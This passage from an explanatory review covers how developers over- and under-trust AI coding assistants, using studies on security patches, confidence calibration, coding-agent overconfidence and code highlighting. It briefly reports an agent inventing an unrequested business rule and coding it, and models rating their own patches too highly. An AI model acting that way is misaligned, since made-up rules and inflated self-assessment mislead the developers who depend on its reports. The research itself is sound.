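Developers can also trust a tool too little. Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026), in *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, used deception to test this. They analysed responses from 79 master's students and 14 professionals, who compared two fixes for each of four real security flaws in Java projects. GPT-4o had written one fix and Claude 3.7 Sonnet the other. Both passed the relevant tests, and the researchers had checked them by hand.

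After participants chose between two fixes, the researchers told them that a person had written one and an AI the other, and let them change their choice. Most ignored the labels, but those who switched tended to move to the fix labeled as human-written, and some admitted a bias against AI.

Switching did no harm here because both fixes worked. In real work, the same bias could lead a reviewer to reject a model's good fix in favour of a colleague's worse one. The bias may also depend on how much effort the alternative takes. Iannone's participants could switch with a click, whereas Perry's would have had to write the code themselves. The same developer might be too suspicious of AI when switching is easy and too trusting when it takes more work.

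Some of the suggestions that METR's developers turned down may also have been correct, so the 44% figure can't separate good judgement from under-reliance.

### Objections to the experiments

Most of these studies are small, and all the models in them are old. Codex dates from 2021, GPT-4o from 2024 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from early 2025. Current models make fewer mistakes, so the rates of insecure code and the 19% slowdown probably don't apply to Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra.

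Developers could become worse at judging their tools even as better models improve their software. Suppose an old model gets 20 of 100 pieces of code wrong and a developer catches 15 of them. A newer model gets only 5 wrong, but the developer has stopped looking closely and catches 2. The share of errors the developer catches falls from 75% to 40%, but the number that get through also falls, from 5 to 3.

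Unfamiliar tasks could also exaggerate the problem. Shen and Tamkin chose Trio because their participants had never used it, and many of the students in Perry's study had little experience with security. But the developers in METR's study knew their projects very well and still misjudged the effect of AI.

A supporter of the learning view could fairly object that the two-hour sessions in the security experiments gave people no time to learn a tool's weaknesses. The objection applies less to METR's first trial, where the slowdown did not clearly shrink during a developer's first 30 to 50 hours with Cursor. Learning to judge a tool may take longer than that, or require feedback that the developers did not get.

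Laboratory participants also lack the usual reasons to be careful. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output, appears to vary with the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result. A developer who will have to fix the code later may read it more closely than a study participant who receives a $30 gift card.

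Companies also test code and have colleagues review it. If an author and a reviewer each independently miss half of the errors, only a quarter get through. But their mistakes may not be independent, because the same plausible comment can mislead both. Many of the insecure programs in Mousavi's study did what the user wanted, so they would also have passed ordinary tests.

### Hallucination or AI help in general

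None of these experiments isolates the effect of hallucination. Perry, Sandoval, Mousavi, Becker and Shen each compared people with an assistant to people without one, or the same people in both situations. Any difference could come from false statements, ordinary code errors, time spent writing prompts, or less practice at solving problems.

*Looks Fine to Me* comes closer because it examines how people respond to output known to be wrong. But a faulty refund rule is only a code error unless the agent also says the rule handles discounts correctly.

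To isolate the effect of hallucination, researchers could give two groups of developers the same faulty program and add a false comment to one group's copy, such as a claim that the program uses a fixed amount of memory. If more developers accepted the copy with the comment, the false comment would be the cause. Repeating the test with a correct program and a true comment would show whether developers had become suspicious of all claims or only false ones.

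## Whether showing uncertainty helps developers check the right code

In the survey by Latif and colleagues, only 25% of developers said they thoroughly read every line of AI-generated code before running it. A tool that showed which code was most likely to be wrong could help developers decide what to read. But this would work only if the tool's confidence separated correct code from incorrect code, and if developers responded to it sensibly.

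### How people judge a model's confidence

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024, later published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*) asked 301 people to estimate how likely a model's answers were to be right. Each person saw a model's answers to 40 questions, usually with explanations. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions. The researchers calculated each model's confidence from its token probabilities but did not show it to the participants.

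In the first experiment, 122 people read the models' ordinary explanations. In the second, 179 people read answers of three lengths that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". The table reports AUROC, which measures how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, with 0.5 as chance.

| Whose confidence | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
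| People reading ordinary explanations | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| People reading wording that matched the model's confidence | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

People reading ordinary explanations could barely tell right answers from wrong ones, although the models' probabilities contained useful information about which were right. They also overestimated the two models tested on multiple-choice questions. Their confidence differed from the models' accuracy by an average of 26 percentage points for GPT-3.5 and 29 for PaLM 2. Wording the explanations to match the models' confidence reduced these gaps to 15 and 23 points.

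Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at recognising errors. The AUROC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for answers with only a statement of confidence, a difference that could be due to chance.

The matched-wording result comes from a simulation. Participants saw the different wordings regardless of the model's confidence, and the researchers later kept only the responses where the wording matched the confidence. They also chose the cut-offs between "not sure", "somewhat sure" and "sure" that gave the best results on those same responses. This probably made the method look slightly better than it is, but for GPT-3.5 the average AUROC over all the cut-offs they tried was still 0.65.

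Wording matched to the model's confidence helped people judge the model, but it did not make their own answers to the multiple-choice questions more accurate. Most participants lacked the knowledge to correct the model even when they doubted it. Developers are in a better position because they can run the code or read the documentation.

Other experiments suggest that the form of a warning matters. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, half of which were wrong. Shading the uncertain words made people agree with the model more often. Showing uncertainty for each step of the reasoning made them less likely to search the web or check the links provided, perhaps because they felt the answer had already been checked. Neither way of showing uncertainty reliably improved accuracy.

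*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises a similar experiment with 400 people. Disclaimers and highlighted words reduced over-reliance in some cases, but generally did not help people tell when to rely on the model. A warning that makes people doubt every answer equally will reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance.

### Estimating confidence in a program

Researchers have three main ways to estimate how likely a generated program is to be right:

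- **Token probability.** They average or multiply the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens it wrote.
- **Agreement between samples.** They have the model write several programs for the same task and measure how similar they are, ideally by running them all on the same inputs.
- **Self-assessment.** They ask the model for a percentage, or ask whether the code is correct and use the probability it gives to "true".

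Spiess, Gros and colleagues (2024) tested the first and third methods on older models, including GPT-3.5, in *Calibration and Correctness of Language Models for Code*. In one task, GPT-3.5 filled in a missing line in each of 1,988 functions from real Python projects, and about 33% of its lines passed the projects' tests. Even among lines with an average token probability above 90%, only 52% passed.

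The table shows skill scores for GPT-3.5 on this task. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than giving every line a 33% chance of passing, which is the average rate. Rescaling uses past test results to convert the raw confidence into a more realistic probability.

| Confidence measure | Raw | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | −0.87 | 0.08 |
| Product of token probabilities | −0.03 | 0.07 |
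| True-or-false self-check | −0.13 | 0.00 |
| Stated percentage | −0.92 | 0.00 |

The average token probability overestimates the chance that a line of code is correct, because one wrong token can break the line. If a line has 20 tokens, each with a probability of 95%, the average is 95% but the product is 36%.

A skill score of 0.08 is low but not useless, since the German weather service treats 0.05 as the minimum for a good forecast. Spiess and colleagues reached 0.15 by also showing the model five similar completions and whether each had passed its tests. But rescaling has to suit the task. When they took a conversion learned from single lines and applied it to whole functions, the average skill score fell from 0.12 to −1.28.

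Newer work on small models is no more encouraging. In *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation*, Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026) compared 17 measures on four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The best measure had an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.70, depending on the model and problem set, and no measure was consistently best. Having a model judge the code gave an AUROC of only 0.51 to 0.63.

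Selecting the programs a model was most confident in raised the pass rate on some problem sets and lowered it on others. On short introductory problems, 46% of CodeLlama's programs passed overall, compared with 66% of the tenth it was most confident in. On a harder set that made more use of libraries, 6.5% passed overall, but none of the most confident tenth did. A team that chose its confidence threshold using the first set would have been misled on the second.

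Agreement between sampled programs can indicate that they are correct because, as *UCoder* (2025) explains, correct programs give the same outputs while incorrect ones fail in different ways. *Functional Entropy* (2026) found that comparing what programs do works better than comparing their text, because text comparison tends to group right and wrong programs together. However, measuring agreement gives the highest confidence to mistakes that the model repeats in every sample, as it does with many invented package names.

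The size of the majority can also mislead. *Using Semantic Distance to Estimate Uncertainty in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) describes two tasks where ten programs each split eight to two, but the results differed in correctness. It proposes measuring how far apart the groups' outputs are as well.

### Confidence in coding agents

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested much stronger models on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro. After an agent wrote a patch, a second agent running the same model inspected it and estimated the chance that it was correct. In another version, the second agent had to look for bugs before estimating.

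| Model | Patches that were right | Average estimate | AUROC, ordinary review | AUROC, bug-hunting review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.55 | 0.64 |

All three models were badly overconfident, and their estimates barely distinguished good patches from bad ones. Looking for bugs lowered the share of failed patches with estimates of 70% or higher from 72% to 45%. For GPT-5.2 Codex, it lowered estimates for good and bad patches almost equally, so the model was no better at identifying the bad ones.

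Estimates made before any code existed had slightly higher AUROCs than ordinary reviews of the finished patch. The differences could be due to chance, but Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch can distract the reviewer from how hard the task was. The models tested are about a year old, and newer ones may judge their own work better.

Most of this research also measures only whether code works. *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (2026) notes that few earlier studies tested whether confidence predicts security. Insecure code can pass ordinary tests, so it could rightly score high on all of these measures.

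### Highlighting doubtful code

Developers say they want this kind of information. *Configurable AI Coding Assistants* (2026), a study with 56 experienced developers, found that confidence scores and thresholds were among the settings they most wanted to control. Their preference doesn't show that these features would help, and experiments with highlighted code have had mixed results.

Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, gave 30 programmers three short Python tasks, each with a faulty solution from Codex. One solution had no highlights, and another highlighted tokens to which Codex had given a low probability. The third highlighted tokens that programmers were likely to edit, based on what earlier participants had changed in the same code.

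| | No highlights | Improbable tokens | Likely edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time, with a 10-minute limit | 9.3 minutes | 9.6 minutes | 8.6 minutes |
| Unit tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |

People finished significantly faster when likely edits were highlighted than when improbable tokens were. The differences in tests passed could be due to chance. Highlighting improbable tokens had no measurable benefit over plain code.

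In one task, for example, the program was supposed to convert a number to base 7 but added an extra zero to every result. The likely-edit highlight marked that zero, while the probability highlights marked correct words such as `class` and `if`. A model may give a low probability to a variable name because many names would work, and a high probability to a familiar line that is wrong for the task.

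The likely-edit highlights were close to a best case because they were based on corrections people had already made to the same programs. A real tool would have to predict edits to new code. It would also learn little about faults that programmers usually miss, since programmers rarely correct them.

Highlights can't mark missing code either. Deleting the extra zero was enough to pass the supplied tests, but the program still failed in one unusual case because the code to handle it was missing. Eight people, spread fairly evenly across the three conditions, submitted this incomplete fix.

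HiLDe (Anaya González, Rothkopf and colleagues, 2025) is a coding assistant that tries to highlight only choices that matter. A second model judges whether each alternative would change the program's behaviour or only its style. For example, if HiLDe writes `sha256` to protect a password, it can highlight that choice, offer the stronger `scrypt` and explain the difference.

Eighteen programmers, mostly students, used both HiLDe and an ordinary assistant on security tasks, and wrote significantly fewer vulnerabilities with HiLDe. The study doesn't separate the effect of the highlights from that of the alternatives and explanations. The alternatives and explanations may have mattered more than the highlights, because participants in the study by Vasconcelos and colleagues complained that they couldn't tell from a highlight alone what to change.

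### A warning on 100 changes

Suppose an assistant makes 100 changes to a program and 10 are faulty. A warning flags 8 of the faulty changes and 18 of the 90 sound ones.

| | Faulty | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8 | 18 | 26 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 72 | 74 |

A developer who reads only the flagged changes has 74% less to read. About 31% of the flagged changes are faulty, compared with 10% overall and 2.7% of the unflagged ones. As a yes-or-no signal, this warning has an AUROC of 0.80, higher than that of any measure in the studies by Rathnasuriya and Yang and by Kaddour and colleagues.

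Whether the warning reduces how many faults get through depends on what the developer does with the time saved. Suppose a developer reading carefully normally finds half of all faults, but finds three-quarters when they know a change is suspect.

| What the developer reads | Changes read | Faults found | Faults left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything, without a warning | 100 | 5 | 5 |
| Flagged changes only, with the usual care | 26 | 4 | 6 |
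| Flagged changes only, with extra care | 26 | 6 | 4 |
| Flagged changes with extra care, the rest with the usual care | 100 | 7 | 3 |

The last approach finds the most faults but saves no reading, and it may be hard to sustain. A developer would read an average of 37 unflagged changes for each fault, and would soon learn to expect none. One participant in the highlighting study said of unmarked code, "I'll just assume it thinks it's fine". The warning missed the two remaining faults, so they may also be the most plausible ones.

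The study's editing data don't show whether highlights cause programmers to neglect unmarked code. When likely edits were highlighted, programmers left 87% of unmarked tokens unchanged, and the published figures imply that they left about 87% of the same tokens unchanged without highlights. The share for all tokens in plain code was lower, at 79%, because it included the most error-prone tokens, which the highlights would have marked.

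A team can check a sample of unflagged changes to learn what its warning misses, but ten chosen at random from the 74 would include a fault only about a quarter of the time. The team also has to repeat the check when the model changes. Some changes, such as one that deletes customer records, deserve a careful reading whether or not they are flagged.

### Checks that don't depend on confidence

A failing test can reveal a fault that neither the model nor the developer suspected. A type checker, which looks for values of the wrong kind, applies the same rules to every line no matter how confident the model was. Running both on all 100 changes could catch the two unflagged faults without anyone reading the other 72 unflagged changes.

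These checks find only certain kinds of fault, just as a registry check finds a missing package but not a malicious one. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) describes an agent working in business software, where bad imports and wrong field names produced errors. But nothing stopped the agent from inventing a rule requiring damaged LED boards to be stored in a fridge and writing working code to follow it.

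A second reviewer can catch errors like this, but another language model may not be independent enough. When Kaddour and colleagues asked three models to predict which tasks would succeed, all three agreed on 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. GPT-5.2 Codex also rated its own patches 23 points higher than other models' patches.

When a model writes both the code and its tests, the tests can repeat a mistake about what the code should do. Suppose a shop offers free delivery on orders over $50, but the model writes code that also gives free delivery at exactly $50, and a test that expects this result. The test passes, which gives the developer a false reason to trust the code.

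Reading the tests may not reveal the problem. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, 2026), 86 Python programmers judged assertions, which are statements of what should be true when a program runs. They were right about 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in both cases. The developer would be safer working out what a $50 order should cost from the shop's own rule before looking at the model's test.
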